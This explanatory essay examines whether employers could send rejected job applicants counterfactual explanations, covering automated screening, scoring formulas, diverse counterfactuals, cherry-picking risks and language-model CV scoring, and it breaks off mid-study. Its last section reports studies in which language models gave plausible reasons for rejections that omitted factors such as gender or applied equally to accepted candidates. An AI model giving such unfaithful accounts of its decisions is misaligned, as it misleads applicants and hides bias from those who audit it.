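# Counterfactual explanations as feedback for rejected job applicants

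## Why rejected applicants rarely learn the reason

A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to a case that would have changed the decision. Machine learning researchers developed the idea for people rejected by automated systems, mostly for loans. A bank could tell an unsuccessful borrower that the same application with a somewhat higher income would have been approved. Job applicants are in a similar position, since employers reject most of them, now use software for part of the sorting, and seldom tell them why. The equivalent message to a job applicant might be "with one more year of experience, you would have reached the interview". Whether employers could send such messages truthfully, and whether the messages would help applicants, depends a good deal on how employers reach their decisions and why they now say so little.

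### From application to offer

Hiring for an advertised job normally has four stages. People apply with a CV, a form or both. The employer then screens the applications, using staff, software or both to decide which to reject. It interviews the remaining applicants, sometimes more than once, and makes as many offers as it has places. Applicants can be rejected at any point after they apply, but most rejections come at screening. Applicants also learn the least at this stage, since usually nobody at the firm has spoken to them yet.

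Employers use software heavily at this stage. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical sequence in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The employer's system searches an application for particular words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. The system may reject an application that scores below a set threshold before any recruiter has looked at it. According to the ICO's *Key findings* from its talks with employers, employers mainly use such tools for jobs that always attract many applicants, and for graduate or early-career posts, where applicants have little experience.

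A feature is one item of information about an applicant that a decision rule uses, such as years of experience, a degree, or knowledge of a programming language. The rule calculates a score from these features to measure how well the applicant matches the job. The cutoff is the lowest score that gets an applicant through.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* shows what this looks like on a recruiter's screen. The group, which campaigns on privacy, posted mock vacancies on two commercial products in January and February 2026 and applied for them with invented candidates. One product, Manatal, gave each candidate a match score as a percentage; the other, Talenteria, gave one out of ten. Talenteria also let the employer choose a cutoff. The testers set it at 6, so any candidate with a lower score ought to have landed in a "Reject" folder. (In the event the sorting misfired, and several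 low scorers never arrived there.)

Other tools only rank candidates. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) describes one at Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal and employs Kaya. The software predicts a matching score from the text of a job advert and a CV, and recruiters see the best matches from a database of over 160,000 CVs so that they can approach suitable people. Nobody chooses a cutoff, so it falls wherever the person reading stops. An HR manager there described starting at the top and stopping at 30 qualified candidates, although page two might hold just as many, and a recruiter admitted to losing concentration at around the twentieth CV.

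The ICO found that some employers begin the hiring process with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or holds a required qualification. These employers reject anyone who gives a wrong answer, without calculating a score.

The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. However good the applicants are, 99 in every 100 will be rejected. Interviews are limited too, because they take up staff time. *Woes of the job hunt and the AI big bet* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports an international survey of recruiters and hiring managers in which one application in 20 led to an interview. At that rate, the company in the ICO's example would interview 500 people and reject 9,500 without meeting them. An employer with room for 500 interviews in effect sets its cutoff at the score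 of the 500th-best applicant. The 501st fails, perhaps narrowly, and might have passed in a year with weaker applicants.

### How common automated screening is

Estimates of how many employers use software to screen applicants vary widely, and nearly all come from companies with something to sell. Resume Genius, a CV-writing service, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members and put the use of AI to screen CVs at 58%. CV-Library, a British job site, surveyed nearly 500 recruiters and put it at 28%, according to Her Agenda's *AI Is Filtering Out Top Candidates in Hiring, Recruiters Admit*. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* gives 39% for the North American employers that take part in its annual recruiting benchmark.

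Surveys disagree even more about whether software rejects people by itself, which matters more to applicants. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from MyPerfectResume, another CV-writing service, draws on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US human resources employees. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports that 65% of them said AI automatically rejects candidates before human review. About a quarter of respondents said that 25% or less of applicants are rejected this way, another quarter said 26% to 50%, and 11% said 51% to 75%. In a different Resume Genius survey, summarised in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and a further 19% said that it screens out some candidates under rules that people have set. Those two answers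 total 25%, far below the 65% in the MyPerfectResume survey.

The wording of the questions must account for some of the gap. Some of it may also come from employers who do not know the answer. After speaking to more than 30 employers, the ICO concluded that some may wrongly class their tools as supporting a human decision when the tools are making it. Its doubts about human involvement were strongest for rejections. Thirty-odd employers are too few to represent the economy, but the ICO has no product to sell. An employer that is unsure whether anyone took part in a rejection is badly placed to explain it to the applicant.

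Surveys of applicants have similar problems. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports a survey of 2,832 active job seekers by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. In the past year, 81% of those in the US had lost a role without speaking to anyone at the hiring company. The figure was the same in the UK and Ireland, 85% in Australia and 86% in Germany. *AI Hiring in 2026* (2026), by Enhancv, another firm in the CV trade, gives a much lower figure for the US, with 50.5% of job seekers "rejected without a word". The two questions differ slightly, since a rejection by personal e-mail would fit the first description but not the second. Neither figure measures the share of rejections that happen in silence, because someone with ten interviews and one silent rejection counts the same as someone who was always rejected in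 silence. Among Enhancv's silently rejected job seekers, 64% suspect that an algorithm decided, but they have no way of checking.

### What a rejection message contains

Some rejected applicants receive no message. Fortune's *Job seekers aren’t imagining things* (March 2026) reported that "ghosting", where an employer stops replying, had reached a three-year high.

Applicants who do hear back mostly get a polite message with little information. Uoti (2019), in *Explanations in rejection letters to non-interviewed external applicants*, a master's thesis at the Turku School of Economics, analysed 106 e-mails that 84 multinational organisations had sent to applicants in Finland. All but one contained a thank-you, and 83% contained an apology, usually no more than the word "unfortunately". Some kind of reason appeared in 69%. The most common reason, given in 57.5% of all the e-mails, was that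 many people had applied. Twelve e-mails stated that the employer had chosen the most qualified applicants, and ten described the selection criteria. Only two included anything about the applicant's own application.

Asking for more was not easy either. About 40% of the letters came from a no-reply address, and only seven invited the applicant to get in touch for details. One had an unfilled placeholder instead of the sender's name. The share of letters that gave an explanation depends on whether a remark about the number of applicants counts as one. Uoti counted such remarks. An earlier Finnish study by Keckman apparently did not, and found explanations in only 15% of a hundred letters.

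Rejection letters have relied on stock phrases for decades. In *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021) cite a 1988 count in which 38% of letters referred to the quality of the other applicants, 19% to the quality of the person rejected, and 14% to a lack of fit with the position. For their own experiment at an Indian staffing company, they wrote three text messages in the same style. One described the people selected as "closer matches for the position", another described them as "better qualified for the position", and the third gave no reason. An applicant could not work out from any of these what to change.

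The employer may well have a more specific explanation. In Privacy International's trial, both products wrote short summaries for the recruiter. According to one summary, for a legal post, the candidate had under three years of relevant experience and needed seven for a higher score. This is close to the reasoned rejection that some job seekers in Kaya and Bogers's study considered part of fair treatment. However, neither product showed how it got from such remarks to the score, and a summary may not name what actually produced the score.

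### Why employers say so little

The most obvious reason is lack of time. *Recruitment Is Broken*, from SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, describes employers inundated by applicants who use AI tools to apply in bulk. A Troy Media columnist argues that a single posting can bring in hundreds or thousands of applications, and that individual feedback on that scale is uneconomic even for organisations that would like to give it. At five minutes each, personal notes to 9,500 rejected applicants would take one person about 790 hours, or some twenty working weeks.

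Fear of legal risk is perhaps the most important reason, according to *Why employers are stingy with job-interview feedback* (2024), because the US and the UK both forbid hiring decisions on grounds such as race, sex or disability, and employers avoid any remark that a court might take as a sign of discrimination. UpCounsel's *What Is a Job Rejection Letter?* recommends writing only that the firm chose another candidate, not that the candidate was better qualified, because in a lawsuit that claim would give the applicant's lawyer grounds to go through everyone's applications. In Fortune's *What to say to your job applicant rejects* (2013), a law firm partner suggests that employers who insist on giving feedback should limit it to the essential functions of the job. The risk may be smaller than employers fear, since suits over a refusal to hire are notoriously hard to bring in the US.

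Giving a specific reason can also constrain an employer's later hiring. An HR columnist in Comstock's warns employers who are about to reopen a search against naming a missing qualification, in case they end up hiring somebody else without it. She suggests saying instead that there were many qualified candidates, which is roughly what Uoti found in the letters. Fortune's 2013 article attributes part of the silence to laziness, with companies sending whatever stock text their applicant-tracking software generates.

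Employers are also under little pressure to give reasons. In its official guidance *Being rejected or told not to apply*, Acas, the UK's workplace advisory body, tells applicants that they may ask for an explanation and feedback, but that the employer does not have to give either. Further rules apply to decisions made by software alone. Acas encourages employers to respond, partly because feedback can show people what to do differently next time.

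Counterfactual explanations could partly address the complaint about time. If software already holds the features, the score and the cutoff, it might also produce the explanation, with almost no extra work per applicant. This would not reassure the lawyers, since each explanation would be a specific written reason for rejecting an identifiable person.

### The argument in seven premises

The case for sending rejected applicants counterfactual explanations rests on more than cheap computation. Set out in full, it runs as follows.

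1. There is a smallest change to the application that would have been enough to get it through, and someone can identify it.
2. The rejection came from a rule, and it is possible to find out what that rule would have returned for an altered application.
3. The applicant can make the change, by their own actions and at a cost they can bear.
4. Making the change is improvement: it leaves the applicant better at the job, and does not only raise the score.
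5. The change will still succeed next time, when the applicant comes back with a new application.
6. Hearing about the change helps the applicant, compared with the usual message or with silence.
7. The employer may tell the applicant, both lawfully and without unfairness to anyone.

Therefore employers can help rejected applicants by telling each of them the smallest change that would have got them through.

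The argument works only if all of these premises hold for the particular applicant who gets the message. A premise may hold for an applicant who lacks a certificate but fail for one who was rejected because of a recruiter's impression. The following sections test each premise in turn, beginning with what a smallest sufficient change is and how to find it.

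## What a counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant

Suppose an employer screens applications for a post with one simple rule. Each year of experience earns two points, each skill that the advert requires earns four, and a professional certificate earns five:

score = 2 × years of experience + 4 × required skills + 5 if certified

The cutoff is 19. One applicant has four years of experience, two of the skills and no certificate. That makes 8 + 8 + 0 = 16 points, so the employer rejects the application. Commercial screening software uses far more features, but this rule is simple enough to check by hand.

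The applicant needs three more points. One extra year raises the score to 18, which still fails. Two extra years or one more skill would raise it to 20, and the certificate would raise it to 21. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) calls a counterfactual valid if the rule returns the desired result for the altered case, so all three passing changes are valid. The argument's first premise was that there is a smallest sufficient change, but here there are three candidates.

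### The original proposal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought counterfactual explanations into the debate about automated decisions with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Lawyers were then arguing over whether European data protection law gave people a right to an explanation, and much of the argument rested on the assumption that an explanation had to reveal the software's inner workings. The paper proposed describing only how the outcome depended on the facts of the case. In its loan example, the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same person at £45,000, with everything else unchanged.

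Counterfactual explanations draw on an idea from the philosophy of knowledge, where one test of a belief is whether the person would still hold it if the facts were different. If someone trusts a colleague only because she is a Capricorn, they would not trust her if she had been born under another sign, whether or not astrology is right. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of this kind about a decision maker, so it can be accurate even when the decision maker's reasons are poor.

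Wachter and colleagues say counterfactual explanations should help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result in future. The rejected applicant might learn that the certificate counted. If they hold it and the software missed it in their CV, they have grounds to contest the rejection. An applicant without the certificate learns one thing that would have got them through. Wachter and colleagues want people to receive these explanations on request for every automated decision, including favourable decisions and those in which a human also took part.

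Counterfactual explanations serve some of the three aims better than others. Verma and colleagues observe that counterfactuals do not explicitly answer the "why" part of a decision, and only suggest how to reach another outcome. An applicant who reads about the certificate cannot know that half of their 16 points came from experience, or that the employer counts experience at all. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may not be enough for someone who needs to understand how the system works. Their case is strongest for changing a future result, which is the aim that matters most here.

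### The formula

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues turn the training of a model round. In training, a developer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit. Here they hold the weights fixed and adjust the data of one case, by solving

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the application as submitted, with four years, two skills and no certificate. x′ is an altered application, and the search covers all such alterations. f is the decision rule, and f(x) is 16. y′ is the result the applicant wants. The squared term measures how far the altered application's result is from y′, d measures how far the altered application is from the original, and λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to d.

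When λ is zero, the best altered application is the original, since no other application is closer to it. If only experience can vary, the target is 19 points, and each extra year adds 0.25 to d, then at λ = 0.1 the best answer adds about 1.2 years and reaches 18.4 points. At λ = 1 it adds 1.47 years and reaches 18.94, and at λ = 10 it adds almost exactly 1.5 years and reaches about 19. In practice, the programmer keeps raising λ until the result is close enough to the target.

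The formula treats every feature as a quantity that can take any value, which suits years better than skills. If only skills could change, the result would be to add three-quarters of a skill. Wachter and colleagues had this problem in their own tests, where race, coded as 0 or 1, came out at 0.3 or −1.0. They solved it by fixing race first at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the closer answer. Using only whole numbers creates another problem for the applicant. No single whole-number change gives exactly 19 points, and the nearest application that does has the certificate but only three years of experience. Taken literally, this means the applicant should get certified and lose a year of experience. An easy fix is to have f return "pass" or "reject" instead of a score, so that any total of 19 or more is equally good. Verma and colleagues use this simpler version, searching for the closest case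 that has the desired result.

That leaves the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

One way to measure how far a counterfactual is from the applicant is to divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results. The MAD is the median distance of people's values from the median value, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to put the whole change into a few features, which makes the explanation shorter.

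Their test on law students shows how much the explanation depends on the choice of distance formula. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would raise or lower each student to the average prediction. One student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, got three different answers from the same network. Plain squared differences gave a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 20.6. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. Adjusting for the spread of each feature gave 2.9 and 34.1. The MAD formula left the grade average at 2.7 and raised only the exam score, to 34.9. For both black students among the five, the answer also included becoming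 white, a finding that matters for discrimination.

### Which change is smallest

The MAD formula divides each change by that feature's typical spread among applicants, so its advice can vary with who else applied, even if the applicant, the rule and the cutoff stay the same. Suppose the typical spread is one skill and four years of experience. One more skill then has a distance of 1 and two more years a distance of 0.5, so experience is the smaller change. If most of the other applicants are recent graduates, the spread in experience might be one year. Two more years then have a distance of 2, and the skill is the smaller change. The formula doesn't work for the certificate, because the MAD of a yes-or-no feature is zero unless applicants split exactly in half. Whoever runs the system has to choose another scale for it.

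Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make the same objection about loans. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, and neither figure has anything to do with the borrower's life. They would rather measure a change by its real cost in money, effort or time. With some invented but plausible costs, the applicant's options look like this:

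| Change | New score | Items changed | Months needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more required skill | 20 | 1 | 4 | £300 |
| Certificate | 21 | 1 | 2 | £900 |
| Two more years of experience | 20 | 1 | 24 | £0 |

The three changes tie on the number of items changed. The certificate takes the fewest months, and two more years in the applicant's current job costs the least money. The skill is lowest on neither measure, but it is the best compromise for many people. If the applicant would pay £100 to avoid a month's wait, the skill costs them the equivalent of £700, the certificate £1,100 and the experience £2,400. The skill has the lowest combined cost for anyone who values a month at between £15 and £300. Only the applicant knows how much they value a month, and this varies from person to person, as do the time and money a given change takes.

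### Four other things the employer could write

The counterfactual explanation for the applicant might read: "If you had held the certificate and the rest of your application had been the same, you would have reached the interview stage." Several similar-looking sentences mean something else.

One is a list of the most important features: "The main factors in your score were your experience (8 points) and your required skills (8 points)." This is true, but it omits the certificate, which contributed nothing to the score, even though adding it would raise the score more than another skill or year of experience would. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) compares counterfactuals with SHAP, a widely used method for weighting features, and shows that a feature with a large weight may not affect the decision at all. Microsoft's *Open-source library provides explanation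 for machine learning through diverse counterfactuals*, which mentions the screening of job applicants, adds that some important features, such as age, can't be changed. A list like this also doesn't show how much a feature would need to change. An applicant who took it as advice and came back with one more year of experience would score 18 and fail again.

American lenders have long had to give "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, these must be the actual reasons, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. If the same approach were applied to hiring, a rejected applicant might be told only "length of experience."

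The commentary offers two methods of picking the reasons, which can give different results. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff. If those people averaged 10 points for experience, 8 for skills and 1.5 for the certificate, the applicant is furthest behind on experience, so that is the reason. The lender may instead compare the applicant with everyone who applied. If they averaged 4.5, 10 and 0.5, the applicant is furthest behind on skills, and the notice would read "Number of required skills". Barocas and colleagues point out that neither method measures what it would take to cross the cutoff. They see principal reasons as a justification for the decision, which may highlight a hopeless deficiency, and counterfactuals as guidance, which highlights a near miss. In April 2026 the CFPB amended the regulation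 behind these notices, but the duty to give reasons is not among the three areas that Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists.

A recruiter who is asked for feedback may describe the person who got the job: "The person we appointed had seven years of experience, four of the required skills and the certificate." That person would score 35, and the applicant could easily conclude that they need all of it, although any one of the three changes would have got them past screening. But passing screening only earns an interview, and someone with 20 points might still lose the job to this person. The counterfactual sentence covers only the screening decision, not the offer.

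*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) distinguishes counterfactuals that use artificial cases from those that use actual records. With actual records, the employer might compare the rejected applicant with the lowest-scoring successful one, who has, say, five years of experience, one skill and the certificate, for 19 points. This combination is realistic, since somebody has it. But the two applications differ in three ways, and in one of them the successful applicant is weaker, so the comparison does not show which change would have been enough. It also reveals details of someone else's application.

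Last, the counterfactual sentence describes the employer's rule and does not imply causal claims about the world, such as "The certificate will make you better at this job" or "Taking the course will get you an interview." Like the belief about Capricorns, it can be accurate even when the rule is foolish. Wachter and colleagues deliberately use no causal model and treat features as if each could change alone. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals without one, for instance to find errors in their data.

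The omission is more serious when the explanation is used as advice about the future. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a borrower raises their income by changing jobs, but this resets their length of employment, so they may still be refused. One change can also bring about another that helps. If the job applicant takes a year to learn the extra skill while working, they return with five years of experience and three skills, which earn 22 points rather than the 20 the explanation led them to expect.

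### Someone has to choose

Any one of the three changes would be enough for the applicant to pass, so none of them is necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactual explanations into sufficient and necessary reasons, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones. "You were rejected because you have no certificate" would therefore be a misleading summary, because people without the certificate can pass, and the employer could just as truthfully have mentioned skills or experience.

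Explanations for the same applicant can also vary with real data. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset, and the explanations varied widely. Which explanation an applicant receives is partly accidental. If a program looks for the fewest changes and keeps the first of three tied answers, the order of the columns in a database may determine what the applicant spends the next year working on.

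The employer can also choose an explanation that benefits itself. If it wants fewer repeat applications, it could mention experience, which keeps the applicant away for two years. If it runs paid courses, it could mention the certificate. It could also pick an answer that hides discrimination. Barocas and colleagues worry about this power in general, because the employer or lender has to settle every question that the law and the technical proposals leave open, and may do so in its own interest.

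An outsider would struggle to notice a cherry-picked explanation. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the measure the provider actually used. They simulated a provider that claimed to minimise the number of features changed but secretly steered away from certain features. An auditor with the provider's code found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first hundred revealed the cherry-picking. Someone who sees only the explanations, as rejected applicants do, has almost no chance of detecting it. Hinns and colleagues also found that changing the random starting point of the search could alter the explanations more than the cherry-picking did.

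They therefore recommend fixing the measure, algorithm, starting points, and tie-breaking rule in advance, preferably through standards for a whole sector. The employer would announce, before anyone applies, that it reports the change that takes the fewest months. The applicant might still prefer another answer, but the employer could no longer pick one to suit itself afterwards.

### Offering several answers

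The other remedy is to report more than one change and let the applicant choose. Wachter and colleagues already suggested this, since their search, started from different random points, can end at different answers. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a method for the purpose called DiCE. It looks for a set of k altered cases, c₁ to cₖ, all at once. As *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets it out, the method minimises

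(1/k) · sum of yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) · sum of dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first two terms resemble those of the original formula, but are averaged over the set. yloss is the gap between an altered case's result and the desired result y, and dist is the altered case's distance from the actual application x. The third term is new and measures how much the members of the set differ from one another. It is zero if two members are identical, and it is subtracted, so more diversity lowers the total. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and diversity count. If λ₂ were zero, the program could return the same change three times. With a large enough λ₂, the applicant might read, "Any one of these would have been enough: one more of the required skills, the certificate, or two more years of experience."

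This message is better than any one of the three alone, because applicants know their own savings and plans and can pick the easiest change without the employer having to ask. Barocas and colleagues point out that to pick the best single answer for someone, a decision maker would need to know about their health, family and finances, which is a lot to tell a firm that has just rejected you. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) also cites an experiment in which people who received several explanations understood a decision better, and were more satisfied, than people who received one.

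Laugel and colleagues question how most methods define diversity. The most common definition is based on how far apart the answers are numerically, so "two more years" and "three more years" might count as different. To the applicant, these are the same advice, except that the second asks for an unnecessary extra year. Laugel and colleagues think the useful kind is diversity in actions, where each answer asks the applicant to do something recognizably different.

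There may also be few distinct counterfactuals to find. Many methods let the user ask for any number of them, but the extra ones tend to be redundant. In the applicant's case, three single changes would each be enough to reach 19 points, and every other way of adding enough points includes one of them. For example, one more year and one more skill would score 22, but the skill alone was enough, so a fourth answer would add nothing useful. Complex rules with dozens of features may instead have hundreds of distinct answers, and someone must again decide which few to show.

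Finally, a list of counterfactuals can reveal the employer's scoring rule. Suppose the employer gives the applicant's score as 16 now, 20 with another skill, 21 with the certificate and 20 with two more years of experience, against a cutoff of 19. The applicant can work out that a skill is worth four points, the certificate five and each year two, which is the employer's entire scoring system. Without the scores, working this out would take messages from many applicants, and a complicated model would take many more. Even so, the Microsoft article presents it as an advantage of DiCE that a handful of counterfactuals can approximate a model's behaviour around a given case. Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms worried about trade secrets or gaming will let applicants explore so freely. Wachter and colleagues expect that a reasonable limit on the number of counterfactuals would reduce the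 danger, but the tighter the limit, the more it matters who decides which ones to leave out.

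## Rejections made by people and by language models

The sure way to check a counterfactual explanation is to give the altered application to the same decision maker and see whether the decision changes. The argument's second premise is that this check is possible, because a rule produced the rejection.

A fixed scoring model meets the premise almost by definition, because it gives the same application the same score every time. The points rule with the cutoff of 19 gives the applicant 21 with the certificate today and will give 21 next week. The same is true of a model with two hundred features, since nobody has to understand it to change one entry and run it again. But the employer has to keep the version that made the decision. Talenteria (2026), one of the two firms whose products Privacy International tested, wrote in its reply to the group that it releases a new version about once a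 month, so an applicant who asks in June about a rejection in March could easily get an answer about a different rule. The software's score must also have decided the case. Talenteria now lets recruiters replace that score with their own, and once a recruiter has done so, a counterfactual for the software's score doesn't explain the rejection.

### Recruiters' stated reasons

A recruiter who has rejected an application cannot judge an altered version as if they had never seen the original. They can say whether a certificate would have changed their decision, but that is a prediction by someone who knows the outcome and may want to defend it. Showing the altered application to a colleague tests a different person's judgment. Talenteria notes that even qualified reviewers sometimes weigh the same CV differently, and although it says this in defence of its own software, the point is hard to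 dispute.

So the applicant depends on the recruiter giving a faithful reason, meaning one that names what really decided the case. In the classic experiments on this, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005, *Constructed Criteria*) asked participants to assess an applicant for police chief. Some saw a man and others a woman, and the applicant was either tough and streetwise or well educated and good at communicating. Participants rated the same qualities alike in men and women, but favoured the man by rating whichever qualities he had as more important for the job. In a further experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who had to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

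If recruiters behave like this, their reasons are sincere but useless to applicants. A rejected woman might read that the job needed more formal education, get a degree, and then find that street experience now counted for more. The counterfactual would already have been false when she received it, because an educated woman would have been rejected too.

The finding has not held up well. For *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the police chief experiment with a much larger sample. Male evaluators slightly favoured the women, by 0.13 of a standard deviation, and female evaluators showed almost no preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria, though evaluators who considered themselves highly objective did shift them in the women's favour. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators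 to discriminate against women. Tierney and colleagues think the best explanation is that people have become wary of such studies and of looking sexist in them. If so, hiring simulations would be a poor guide to real recruiters, whether they show bias against women or in their favour.

They did not repeat the experiment on committing to criteria in advance. The closest support they report comes from a study of how people judge research on child care, which is quite different from hiring. Participants dismissed the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs, unless they had decided which method was better before seeing any results.

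This evidence does not establish that recruiters usually give false reasons. But even an honest recruiter cannot show that a particular reason is true, which is a more basic problem for the second premise.

### Scoring rubrics

A scoring rubric gives a person something close to a rule. The employer writes it before anyone reads an application, listing the criteria, what earns how many points on each, and the cutoff. The points rule is a rubric that a recruiter could apply by hand. Once the recruiter has filled it in, anyone can answer the counterfactual question by adding up the points again. If the employer settles the weights after meeting a favourite candidate, the rubric does not protect against shifting criteria.

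Rubrics work best for facts such as years of experience and certificates. Suppose the employer also gives up to five points for the covering letter, and an applicant gets two, leaving their total at 18, one point short. "One more point for your letter would have been enough" is true, but it doesn't tell the applicant what the letter should have contained, and the recruiter can only guess how they would have scored a different letter. The employer can reduce the guesswork by describing each level, for instance three points for a letter that describes one relevant project and the applicant's part in it. The more exact the descriptions, the more the letter can be treated like any other feature, but the less credit applicants can get for good qualities the rubric doesn't list.

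A reader who dislikes an application can also mark down the letter until the total falls below 19, and the completed form will look like any other. Having a second person mark the letter without seeing the other scores would expose some of this. A rubric also doesn't record what happens outside it, such as a manager asking for a name to be removed from the list.

### Language models that score CVs

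A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, reads and produces ordinary text. It can judge a covering letter, as a recruiter can. An employer can also run it again, as with a scoring model, but it may give a different answer.

Privacy International's trial of Manatal and Talenteria, published in July 2026, shows how much this can matter to an applicant. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the method. The testers opened free trial accounts as an employer and created ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using descriptions from the group's past adverts. Two members of staff each wrote a plain CV based on their real careers and submitted it to all ten vacancies for their role, each time as a different candidate. In another round, all ten candidates applied to a single vacancy. The testers then repeated the first round with CVs that ChatGPT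 had written from the advert and a list of the person's previous jobs.

Talenteria gave the same legal officer CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of ten, and the same technologist CV scores from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when all the copies went to one vacancy. Manatal was steadier with the plain technologist CV, giving eight of the ten copies 28%, but it gave identical copies of a ChatGPT-written one both 55% and 78%. At the cutoff of 6, two of the legal officer candidates failed and the rest passed, so the rejected candidates could accurately have been told that their CV needed no changes to pass.

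The ChatGPT-written CVs scored higher on both products. On Talenteria, every copy of the technologist version scored at least 4.4, even with an unfilled placeholder where the degree should have been, while the plain CV scored at most 3.3. Privacy International also reports a gap of 3.67 points, but this exaggerates the difference because it compares the best ChatGPT-written score with the worst human-written one. Talenteria denies any intentional preference for AI writing, and says that a CV tailored to the advert simply contains more matching terms. The test cannot show whether this explanation is right, because the two CVs differed in content as well as style.

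The test was also small, with two products, two people and ten copies at a time. Talenteria has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to its GPT-5 models, and says it now draws more specific criteria from each advert. Manatal did not reply. The exact scores are probably out of date, but researchers have found similar instability elsewhere.

Some of the variation in a language model's answers is random. The model builds its answer word by word from probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely word each time. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in CV screening, used temperature zero and found minimal variation between repeated runs in small-scale checks. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) had various models rate the same CVs repeatedly. The standard deviation of the ratings ranged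 from nearly 0% of their average for some models to 29.5% for one model on an underqualified CV. An employer can therefore get repeatable scores by choosing the right model and settings.

Repeatable scores may still depend on irrelevant details. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested six openly available models on CVs for 102 fictional candidates in 17 occupations. Each CV had five versions: the original bullet points, a wordier text, one in paragraphs, an AI-polished text, and one with the jumbled layout that document conversion can cause. An automatic check removed versions in which the facts had changed. The models scored each CV separately, and Chen and Xiao compared candidates in pairs. Changing the presentation altered which candidate scored higher, or whether they tied, in 29% to 46% of comparisons.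 The most accurate model put the stronger candidate ahead 78% of the time, but its result still changed in 30% of comparisons. These were small models, and commercial products often use larger ones. But if rewording alone can reverse a result, then when adding a certificate to a CV reverses one, the cause may be the certificate or the change in the text.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Since the software can write, the obvious shortcut is to ask it to explain a rejection. In the Privacy International trial, both products worded their summaries differently for identical candidates. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), such explanations can be incomplete, leaving out something that influenced the answer, or unsound, citing something that did not. In the paper's example, a model has to choose the better qualified of two applicants for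 a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, both described in flattering terms. It gives the woman 74%. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) examined explanations from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, in a similar case. They cited the candidates' age, skills and traits but never their gender, so a man who read them would conclude that he should work on his skills.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, assessed the same CV twice for an IT job, with a different name and pronoun each time. It accepted one candidate and rejected the other, giving plausible reasons for both decisions, but the reasons for the rejection applied equally to the accepted candidate. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, so it cannot show whether the name or chance made the difference.

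In an audit of language-model screening, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) checks whether the model's reasons match the CV. This is easier than checking whether they reflect the model's internal computation, which the paper states its check does not establish.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons a language model gave for rejecting candidates. The candidates were possible answers to factual questions, such as films, each with a short profile. The model picked one and named something missing from another's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. For comparison, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and also tried both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned.

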